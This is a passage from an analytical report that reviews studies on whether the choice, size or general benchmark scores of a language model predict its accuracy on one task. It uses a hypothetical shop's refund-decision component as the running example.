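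Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoDP*, used a model to plan how to prepare medical texts for training other models. It could choose any combination of four kinds of processing, such as cleaning the texts or selecting the best ones, in any order, which gave 65 possible plans, including doing nothing. The system tested each proposed plan by processing a sample of the data, training a small model on it and measuring the result. The planning model then received the scores and proposed better plans, for at most five rounds.

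Huang and colleagues compared two planning models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and repeated the experiment five times with each. The results were almost the same on four of the five datasets. Qwen3-32B did slightly better on the fifth, which had only 100 examples.

### Why the studies differ

The most plausible explanation is that both systems score a model's suggestion before using it. A weaker model can make a bad first suggestion and still end up with a good result, because the score shows that the suggestion was bad. LLM-AutoDP also has only 65 plans to choose from, and five rounds of four plans would cover up to 20 of them. The judges in the legal study had no such score, because no program can calculate the right verdict in a case that divided a court of appeal.

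But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Neither group of researchers repeated its comparison of models without the scoring, so the models might have performed alike anyway. An example from Gao and colleagues points that way. When they asked several leading models directly which columns of the football table to combine, all of them gave the same wrong answer. The models already agreed without the search, which was needed to correct their shared error.

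Checking outputs can also make the choice of model matter more. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, asked 14 open-weight models to write scripts for configuring servers and ran each script to see whether it worked. On the first attempt, nearly all the scripts failed, and the models looked similar, with success rates from 0.2% to 3.5%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and WizardCoder-15B both scored 3.1%, but with ten attempts the chance of at least one working script rose to 8.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and only 3.7% for WizardCoder-15B. A system that ran ten scripts and kept one that worked would therefore do much better with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, because checking can help only when at least one of the scripts works.

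The difference a study finds also depends on which models it compares. Huang and colleagues compared only two, and neither they nor Gao and colleagues tried a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters in the role they were comparing. If Baumann and colleagues had left out their small models, the average risks in their study would also have looked much alike. Easy test cases further reduce the difference between models. One of the four tables in the *PiLLar* study was so simple that the software matched it perfectly without any search.

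Finally, the two reassuring studies report averages. An average can stay the same while many individual results change. For example, two models can both be 92% accurate but make different errors. This matters little to someone preparing a dataset, since several plans may work equally well, but it matters more to a customer who would have received a refund from the other model.

The refund shop has features of both groups. Code can check the delivery date and the price, so the choice of model should make little difference there. But a judgment that a kettle was faulty before the customer dropped it can't be scored immediately, so the shop should expect models to differ on it until a test shows otherwise.

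### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Two models can disagree without either being wrong, because the returns policy may not specify, for example, whether a kettle that has been boiled counts as unused. The four models in *DRIP-R* rarely all chose the same outcome in such cases. An accuracy score can't show which model is better here, but the shop can still measure which outcomes each model tends to choose.

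*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) uses what it calls litmus tests to measure how models balance conflicting goals. In one test, a model assigns workers to tasks for a company and has to balance high revenue against equal pay, without being told how much each one counts. A score of 1 means that the model pursues only revenue, and a score of 0 means that it pursues only equality. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.16. When told to pursue only equal pay, GPT-4o scored 0.02, so it had almost ignored revenue when asked to consider both. Both models did well when given a single goal, which suggests that their scores reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.33, but it was less reliable in the single-goal trials, so its score is harder to interpret.

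Another test offered the models $100 now or a larger sum later. GPT-4o's choices matched an annual interest rate of 7.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's matched 11.9%. At those rates, GPT-4o would wait a year for $110 and Claude would take the $100. In a third test, two copies of a model set prices for competing products. GPT-4o and Claude both kept prices above the competitive level, GPT-4o more so.

Fish and colleagues collected these results between December 2024 and March 2025, and newer models may have different tendencies. A business that lets a model set prices or assign work would need to run such tests on the model it plans to use. If it dislikes the model's tendencies, it can often write its own preference into the instructions. For example, if a shop's policy says that a kettle that has been boiled counts as used and can't be refunded, approving the refund is an error rather than a judgment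 call.

### Errors that models share

If models make different errors, it seems sensible to ask three and follow the majority. If each were right on 92% of yes/no requests and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 1.8% of requests, and the shop's monthly errors would fall from 800 to about 180.

The benefit of voting shrinks quickly when the models are wrong about the same requests. If half of each model's errors fall on requests that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 450 requests a month. If all the errors are shared, it is wrong on 800, the same as a single model, though the shop pays for three. Voting can even increase errors, because if exactly two of the three models are wrong every time an error occurs, the majority is wrong on 1,200 requests a month, or 12%.

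*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different developers. Buying from a second vendor may therefore add less protection against errors than a buyer expects, especially if both models are among the strongest.

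In a yes/no task, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the shop needs to know how often they are wrong together. It can measure this only on cases with known answers. In the football example, the leading models would have voted unanimously for the wrong columns.

Disagreement between two models is still a good reason to have a person review the request. If two models are each wrong on 8% of requests and share half of those errors, they disagree on 800 requests a month. Reviewing these would cost the shop €3,200 and correct the 400 errors that only the first model makes. At €10 for a wrong refusal and €40 for a wrong approval, those corrections would save between €4,000 and €16,000, so the review saves more than it costs as long as the second model costs little to run. The other 400 errors go undetected because both models give the same wrong answer.

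## Whether a larger model is the safer choice

The simplest way for the shop to reduce its errors might be to switch to a bigger model. Bigger models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, but the shop has only one task, so it needs to know how often a bigger model is no better and whether it could predict those cases.

The effect of size is hard to isolate. A 70-billion-parameter model from one company and a 7-billion-parameter model from another also differ in training data, tuning and age. It is fairer to compare models within a family, a series that one developer releases in several sizes and trains in a broadly similar way. Even within a family, developers often change more than the size.

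### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues published the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and described eleven such tasks. In one, the model had to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", and larger models more often wrote "fonder". Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, summarise the causes as strong expectations from training, imitation of unwanted text, and distractors. An unusual refund rule could cause the same kind of error. If most shops accept returns within 30 days and one allows only 14, a model trained on thousands of ordinary policies may apply the 30-day limit.

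Later in 2023 Wei and colleagues tested larger models and found that on many of these tasks accuracy fell with size and then rose again. A decline across three model sizes is therefore weak evidence about how a larger model will perform. Including one solved example in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, also prevented some of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), found that larger and more heavily tuned models answered more questions correctly but also declined fewer. Wrong answers replaced admissions of not knowing, and the models still failed on some easy questions. The newest models in the study date from 2023. In the refund shop, a model with the same tendency would rarely choose "escalate".

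Researchers designed many of the prize tasks to expose failures, so the results do not show how often larger models do worse than smaller ones on ordinary questions. Developers' own figures include some cases where they do. Saxena and colleagues cite the technical report for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images as well as text. The models' accuracy on a counting test falls from 88.4% at 2 billion parameters to 84.9% at 4 billion and 80.5% at 8 billion, and the report does not discuss the decline.

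### A study of 1,485 ordinary questions

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 questions. The questions came from five standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), and ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM (science). For each question, Hakim compared the average accuracy of small models (at most 10 billion parameters) with that of large models (at least 70 billion), ignoring differences of 5 points or less.

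The large models were ahead on 48.1% of the questions, and on another 27.1% nearly all models were right or nearly all were wrong. The small models were ahead on 7.7%, or 115 questions, by an average of 28.4 points. BoolQ, the test most like a yes/no decision component, had the highest share of questions on which the small models were ahead, at 11.3%.

Some of these questions would be on the list even if model size made no difference. Suppose ten small and four large models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the small models would lead by more than 5 points on about 37% of questions and the large ones on about 39%. Real models share many errors, which leaves less room for luck, but the 28.4-point gap is still too high because Hakim measured it on the same answers used to select the questions. Any luck that helped put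 a question on the list also inflates the gap.

But chance would put large and small models ahead about equally often, so it cannot explain why the large models led on six times as many questions as the small ones. The study is stronger evidence that large models usually do better than that small models are reliably better on some questions.

The comparison between small and large models is also largely a comparison across model families. The text mentions eleven large models, but the list of models has only four with 70 billion parameters or more, all versions of Meta's Llama. The small models come from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and several others. Hakim selected the 115 questions because small models did better on them. Even so, the ranges within the Llama family overlap, with the smaller versions scoring 48–68% and the larger ones 41–54%.

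### Whether shorter answers close the gap

Hakim suspected that large models do worse than small ones on these questions because they write too much and introduce errors. To test this, he gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models again, with prompts that asked for short answers. The large models' median reply shrank from 197 to 78 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. When the prompt allowed only the final answer, the large models scored 61.7%, so a little reasoning seems to have helped.

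The results varied widely between the five tests. A negative number in the table means that the large models were ahead.

| Test | Questions | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, short answers | What else changed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points | It now asked for a letter |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points | It now asked for a letter |
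| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points | It now asked for a letter |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points | It now asked for only the essential steps |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points | It now allowed a reason after "yes" or "no" |

The last column suggests another explanation. For the three multiple-choice tests, the usual prompt consisted of the question and the word "Answer:", with no request for a letter. The scoring program then looked for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)" or a lone letter in the final sentence, and marked everything else wrong. It also cut off each reply at 512 tokens. A reply that gave the right answer in words, or was cut off before its conclusion, therefore scored zero. Asking for a letter and one sentence of explanation removes both problems, so part of the improvement may come from the program recognizing correct answers that it would otherwise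 have missed.

BoolQ fits this explanation. Its usual prompt already asked for only "yes" or "no", so the format was clear from the start. The version meant to produce shorter answers allowed up to ten words, and the gap did not change. Hakim instead suggests that questions about a passage need more elaboration.

He checked the scoring program by hand on 200 randomly chosen replies and found that it read 98.5% of them correctly. But that sample would include only a handful of the large models' replies to the 115 questions, where unreadable answers would matter most. GSM8K gives the best support for his view because neither of its prompts asked for a letter, but it contributed only 13 questions, or 52 answers from the four large models.

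Hakim chose the 115 questions because large models had failed them with one particular prompt, and almost any other prompt would have corrected some of those answers. Testing a second prompt that did not ask for brevity would have shown how much of the 26.3-point gain came from brevity. He also did not test short answers on the other 1,370 questions. If short answers lowered the large models' accuracy there by more than about 2.2 points, their overall accuracy would fall despite the gain on the 115.

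Two of the four "large" models in the experiment, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion. The list of models describes the 67-billion one as a base model, meaning it has had no training in following instructions. Hakim also chose the four partly because they tended to write too much, so he calls the measured reduction in the gap an upper bound. But the gain extended beyond the two undersized models to Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of all, which rose from 41.5% to 67.2%.

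The experiment's main lesson for the shop is that a test can make a large model look bad at an easy task if the prompt doesn't say what form the answer should take. The shop should ask every candidate model to reply with one of the three allowed words, and count unreadable replies separately from wrong decisions.

### Models of one family on questions about images

Saxena and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They tested 19 open-weight models that accept both images and text, with sizes from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. The models came from four families, and the study compared them only within the same family. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight standard tests, which sort their questions into subtasks such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. The prompts for multiple-choice questions asked for a letter as the answer.

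For each pair of models and each subtask, the researchers counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. They recorded a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model's count was higher by at least five.

The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of 10,434 comparisons. The smaller model led by five or more questions in 375 (3.6%), and the rest were ties or narrower leads for the smaller model. A buyer who always chose the larger model in a family would therefore usually get the better one and rarely get one that was much worse.

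The exceptions made up 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, a test of visual perception that often requires comparing several images, but only 1.2% on ScienceQA, a test of school science. On BLINK's jigsaw questions, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and the one with 32 billion scored 62%. In another family, Molmo 2, the 4-billion model scored 79.3% on the same questions and the 8-billion model scored 58.7%. Questions about a scene photographed from several viewpoints produced exceptions in all four families. If the shop asked its component to compare a customer's photograph of a broken kettle with a picture from the catalogue, the task would be similar to these, and a larger model might do worse.

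Large increases in model size were safer than small ones. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. More than half of the 375 cases involved neighbouring sizes. An upgrade from 8 to 14 billion parameters therefore deserves more suspicion than one from 2 to 235 billion.

Many of the 375 cases could individually be due to chance. Only 133 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons, and the researchers call these tests exploratory. It is more convincing that thirteen subtasks produced exceptions in at least three of the four model families, which would rarely happen by chance. Three of the researchers also reread 127 of the questions that only the smaller model had got right. They judged that the larger model had made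 a real error in about 84% of them, and that the official answer was wrong or debatable in the rest.

The researchers then asked both models in each pair to reason step by step. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, and they still did worse than the smaller models in about a quarter of the 375 cases. These figures also overstate the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 of the cases. Some recovery was also to be expected, since the researchers had picked cases in which the larger model had done badly. On BLINK, the larger model still did worse in 42% of the cases, compared with 8% on the main set of university-level questions.

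These models improved when they wrote more, unlike Hakim's large models, which improved when they wrote less. No single prompting rule works best for every large model, so the shop would have to try both kinds of prompt.

Some of the larger models use fewer parameters per token than the smaller models they were compared with. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, and a 4-billion-parameter model beat it on jigsaws by 24 points. Excluding all mixture-of-experts models still left 193 cases. The models in the remaining pairs may also differ in training data, tuning or the part that processes images, so the study shows what buyers of these model families would experience but cannot isolate the effect of parameter count.

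### Where larger models did better

Judging text is closer to what the refund component does. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models as judges of other models' answers. The judges had to decide, for example, whether an answer encouraged physical harm, revealed personal information or could damage a brand. The researchers tried five types of prompt and compared the verdicts with a human annotator's labels for 534 items.

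The researchers eliminated small models early, many of them for formatting errors. The first test used 15 harmless items and required readable JSON in at least 90% of replies. Seven models failed, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The next test measured accuracy, and almost all models with 8 billion parameters or fewer failed it, even though the researchers had set a lower bar for models of up to 9 billion. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Several open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the human labels.

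Longer instructions widened the difference between larger and smaller models. The larger open-weight models scored highest when the prompt guided them through the reasoning, while most smaller ones did better with simpler prompts. On the most complicated items, those with two pairs of questions and answers, the reasoning prompt caused models of up to 32 billion parameters to break the required format in 15–26% of replies. A long returns policy with many exceptions might cause similar problems for a small model.

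The ranking by size still had exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Qwen2.5-14B made the final twelve while Gemma 2 27B did not. Large models also made format errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets, and the researchers rewrote their parser to accept its output because they did not want to eliminate such a prominent model so early. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content. Because a single annotator produced the labels, a model could also lose points for a defensible reading.

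Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had models sort 1,000 descriptions of app updates into seven categories, such as new features or privacy changes. The models also labeled 1,000 app reviews by what the customer was reporting, with nine possible labels. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, larger models scored higher on both tasks. On the updates, the Nano, Mini and full versions had F1 scores of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.66, averaged so that rare categories counted as much as common ones.

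Nowak and colleagues write that the same pattern holds consistently for the Claude and Mistral families, but their results include exceptions. Ministral 3B beat Ministral 8B on both tasks, and Claude Haiku 3.5 narrowly beat the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 4 on the reviews.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled examples nearly erased the differences within the GPT-4.1 family, whose three versions then scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.72 on the updates. The smallest Mistral models improved a great deal but stayed behind. At €4 a label, 2,000 examples would cost the shop €8,000, so fine-tuning would take a while to pay off at 10,000 requests a month.

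The study also shows that size can change the kind of error a model makes. On the simpler question of whether an update was innovative at all, GPT-4.1 Nano without fine-tuning found 63% of the innovative updates, and GPT-4.1 found 88%. But Nano wrongly marked about 2.5% of the other updates as innovative, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4.1.

Suppose the shop's models had the same error rates, with valid refund requests in place of innovative updates. The small model would refuse about 2,940 valid requests a month and approve 50 invalid ones. The large model would refuse about 970 and approve 114. At €10 for a wrong refusal and €40 for a wrong approval, the errors would cost about €31,400 with the small model and €14,200 with the large one. The large model is better at these prices, although it would wrongly refund more than twice as many people. If a wrong approval cost more than about €310,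 the small model would be the safer choice.

### Where smaller models were good enough

The office-task study by Haase and colleagues offers the clearest examples of small models outscoring much larger ones. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 8.98 out of 10, and Gemma-3, with 27 billion, averaged 8.92. Llama-3.3, with 70 billion, averaged 8.82, and a DeepSeek model of the same size averaged 8.71. GPT-4o had the highest average, at 9.62.

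Differences of a tenth or two of a point mean little here, because each model did each of the ten tasks only once. The three models that graded the work also agreed poorly with one another, so the researchers based their main results on GPT-4o's grades alone. The scores cannot establish that Phi-4 is better than Llama-3.3, but they suggest that choosing Llama-3.3, which has five times as many parameters, would have brought a buyer no obvious benefit.

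Preparing survey data allows stricter scoring. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models write programs that turned raw files from a long-term British study into 102 finished variables, such as body mass index and household income. They compared the results cell by cell with data that experts had prepared. They wanted models that run on consumer hardware because the rules for such studies often forbid sending the data to an outside service.

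The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right. Scores generally rose with size, but Qwen3.5-9B, at 62.1%, beat Ministral 3 14B, at 52.6%. None of the models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the study cannot show how much accuracy an organization loses by avoiding the largest models. No model fully completed the task on housing tenure in any of its three attempts.

The weaker models' errors were hard to notice. Ministral's programs ran without warnings and produced plausible-looking variables, but in one of them it coded missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. When the researchers used Ministral's data to estimate how income at age 32 differed between people who had been in paid work at 19 and those who had not, the difference changed direction. Gemma's data gave the same results as the experts' data in every analysis the researchers repeated.

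Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model at 8 billion parameters, produced nothing usable. Nixon and colleagues attributed this to the reply format that the surrounding software required, not to the model's programming ability. Deußer and colleagues had no such trouble with a model of the same name when they read its probabilities to choose among fixed options. A small model that fails in one piece of software may therefore work in another, and fixing a format failure is often cheaper than buying a bigger model.

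### Comparing within a family and across families

Most of the surprising wins by small models were over models from other families, which differ in more than size. Nixon and colleagues' results include an unusually clear example of how much those other differences can matter. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have the same total and active sizes, but one generation of training raised the share of variables the model got right from 73.9% to 81.7%.

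A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one because it was trained for a different purpose. Biskupski and Kleber tested ShieldGemma, a filter that Google trained to detect certain kinds of harmful content. With the researchers' own criteria, both the 9-billion and the 27-billion version did about as well as random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller general model, did better than both.

Within families, larger models win more regularly, though not always.

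| Models compared | Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 | Sorting app updates | 0.44 | 0.66 | Nowak and colleagues |
| The same two, fine-tuned | Sorting app updates | 0.71 | 0.72 | Nowak and colleagues |
| Ministral 3B and 8B | Sorting app updates | 0.40 | 0.29 | Nowak and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Preparing survey data | 62% | 74% | Nixon and colleagues |
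| Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | University-level questions with images | 49% | 57% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | Jigsaw questions | 84% | 62% | Saxena and colleagues |

The two Qwen3-VL rows describe the same pair of models. A buyer who saw only the results for university-level questions would choose the 32-billion-parameter model, even though it does worse than the other model on jigsaws.

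### What the shop can infer from size

If the shop knows nothing else about two models of the same family and generation, it should expect the larger one to make fewer errors on refunds. It has more reason to expect this when the difference in size is large, the policy is long and nobody has fine-tuned either model. It has less reason when both models are already large, because further increases in size tend to bring smaller improvements, as Baumann and colleagues found for Llama models.

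Parameter counts are a poor guide for comparing models from different families. A newer model with 9 billion parameters can outperform an older or differently trained one with 14 billion. Many commercial developers do not publish their models' sizes, so buyers must guess them from names and prices.

The safety of a decision component depends on much more than accuracy. Even if a model's size correctly predicts its accuracy, it does not show whether the remaining errors will be wrong approvals or wrong refusals, whether the model will escalate when it should, or whether it will give the same verdict twice. On that last measure, Biskupski and Kleber's smaller judges did slightly better than the large ones. A shop that moves from an 8-billion to a 32-billion model should therefore run both on the same past requests and examine those that only the smaller model decided correctly. If these mostly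 involve one kind of case, such as requests with photographs or an unusual return period, the shop can send those cases to staff and use the larger model for the rest.

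## Whether general benchmark scores predict performance on one task

The shop might learn more from published test scores than from model size. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers report results on dozens of benchmarks when they release a model. None covers the shop's returns policy, but if models that do well in mathematics, programming and science usually do well at everything else, the shop could buy the model with the best overall record and skip its own test.

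### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

There is good evidence that general benchmark scores help predict performance on one task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

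Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found that the main factor explained 74.5% of the variation that 12 benchmarks had in common.

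Zhu also tested how well general scores predict results on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, including one about banking. For each, Zhu predicted the scores of 96 model configurations from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variation. Using several factors instead raised this to 81%, so knowing a model's particular strengths added little. The eleven always included the other three work-related benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

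*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent study. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 newer models, they also predicted each model's scores from five of its own scores and the scores of older models. The median error was 4.8 points, although this figure counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

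The approach dates to at least 2024, when Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced a set of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures and used them to predict results on other tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expects their main measure to be largely a proxy for model size.

### General ability and the remainder

A simple formula separates the part of a score that general ability can predict from the part it cannot:

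*s*(*m*, *t*) = *d*(*t*) + *λ*(*t*) × *g*(*m*) + *r*(*m*, *t*)

Here *s* is the score of model *m* on task *t*. The difficulty term *d* is the score a model with a general ability of zero would get, so it is higher for easy tasks. General ability *g* is one number for each model. The loading *λ* is how many points the score rises when general ability rises by one. The remainder *r* is how much better or worse the model does on this task than expected from its general ability.

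If *d* is 70 and *λ* is 0.5 for refund decisions, a model with a general ability of 40 should decide 90% of requests correctly. If it decides 93% correctly, its remainder is +3, perhaps because its developer trained it on customer-service conversations.

Epoch AI publishes an index of general ability that uses a curved version of this formula, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply the score rises with ability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in the data used to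 fit it.

Some of this formula's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation left unexplained by the main factor, which accounts for about half the variation in its data. A second, much weaker factor combines strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models are at one end of it and GPT-5 is at the other. The remaining factors are small enough that they could be noise.

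The analysis offers two explanations for the main factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so any improvement helps with every task, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to the shop because, in the second case, a model could be excellent at everything its developer worked on and still be mediocre at applying an unusual returns policy.

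How much of the variation in scores the main factor explains depends heavily on the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation, but they measured this on small tables with no missing scores. One table had 13 benchmarks and six models, and five factors would perfectly explain any table of six models.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 950 metrics, and its first factor explains 80% of the variation. The typical remainder is about three times the measurement error, so error alone does not explain it. Because the remainder is spread over many small factors, a second or third general score would capture little of it.

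### How often the weaker model wins

Suppose the shop is considering two models whose general abilities differ by 3 points. If the loading is 1, the stronger model should score 3 points higher on refunds. If the remainders on this task have a standard deviation of 6 points, about two-thirds of models score within 6 points of what their general ability predicts.

The generally weaker model handles refunds better if its remainder exceeds the stronger model's by more than 3 points. If the two remainders are independent and normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. The stronger model's lead is then 3 / 8.5 = 0.35 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that 36% of the time, so the weaker model is the better choice for refunds in about 36% of such cases.

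| Lead in general ability | Weaker model wins if remainders have a spread of 2 points | Weaker model wins if they have a spread of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% | 45% |
| 3 points | 14% | 36% |
| 6 points | 2% | 24% |
| 12 points | less than 0.01% | 8% |

When the lead is 3 points and the spread is 6, a generally weaker model that beats the stronger one on refunds does so by an average of 5.8 points, or 580 of the shop's monthly requests. Across all pairs with this lead and spread, including those where the stronger model wins, a shop that always buys the generally stronger model would score an average of 2.1 points lower on refunds than one that always buys the model that is better at refunds.

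A spread of 6 points is realistic for public benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median prediction error of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 if the errors are normally distributed, though part of that comes from differences in how developers run the tests. On a refund task where both models are about 95% accurate, the spread would be smaller, because neither can gain more than 5 points. The lead would shrink too, and because only the ratio of lead to spread matters, a lead of 1 point with a spread of 2 gives the same 36%.

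Two models from one developer may share some strengths and weaknesses. If the parts of their task scores that general benchmarks don't predict have a correlation of 0.5, the model with the lower benchmark score does better on the task 31% of the time.

The calculation also supports a modest version of the capability-first view. A shop that can't test anything should still buy the stronger model, because that choice will be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

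### Why a strong correlation says little about close candidates

The correlation between general ability and refund scores depends on how much the models differ in general ability. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, from small old ones to the newest large ones, and the remainders again have a standard deviation of 6. General ability then explains 15² / (15² + 6²), or 86%, of the variation in refund scores. But the shop will only consider a few good candidates. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points and the remainders still have one of 6, general ability explains 2² / (2² + 6²), or 10%, of the variation on the same task.

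Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested have a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data were also consistent with no fall. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

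Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release period. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. With so few models, these figures are only suggestive.

Leading models are often close in general ability. The ten best in the data that Ho and colleagues used were within about 0.2 units of each other, roughly four months of progress at the rate they estimated. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 leading models on a programming benchmark and a test of graduate-level science. Scores on the two correlated at 0.72, but the five best programming models spanned only 1.3 points on programming and 9.1 on science.

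Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked how often their predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark. The predictions were right for 92.1% of pairs whose real scores differed by at least 5 points, and for 83.8% of all pairs. This implies that they were right for only about 56% of pairs less than 5 points apart, although that figure is rough because the published percentages are medians over benchmarks. Near-ties are hard to order by any method, and choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models usually does little harm. But a difference of 4 points would still affect 400 of the shop's requests a month.

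### Tasks further from the usual benchmarks

A benchmark that sounds relevant to a task may predict performance on it no better than a general one. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require commonsense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved predictions based on model size and three unrelated benchmarks. The scores helped consistently on only a few tasks, including one about characters with false beliefs. Benchmarks of social reasoning did not predict performance on social tasks especially well. Some of the failed predictions may be due to chance, because some tasks were very small. One had only 31 questions, so a single answer changed a model's score by about 3 percentage points.

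Average scores can also hide differences within one subject. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares models' overall scores in finance with their scores on individual financial skills. The average rank correlation was 0.84 in corporate finance and 0.80 in personal finance for commercial models, but 0.70 and 0.64 for open-source models. An overall finance score would therefore be a weaker guide for a shop running an open model on its own machines. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make their general scores too high.

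Rankings can change even between two sets of cases for the same job. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Organisers ranked entries first on public cases and then on hidden ones. In the planning part, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, but average scores fell by 11.3 points. In the part where agents carried out the work, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams, the true value could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. The entries were complete agents, so differences in their software also affected the rankings. Decision models with similar public scores can likewise get different results on controlled cases.

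### How often a task follows a predictable trend

Those who put capability first also rely on scaling laws. These laws predict a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. The shop therefore needs to know whether its refund decisions improve as that loss falls.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable trend as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Models still improved on some of these tasks, such as those with a sudden jump, but results from small models would not have shown when the jump would come.

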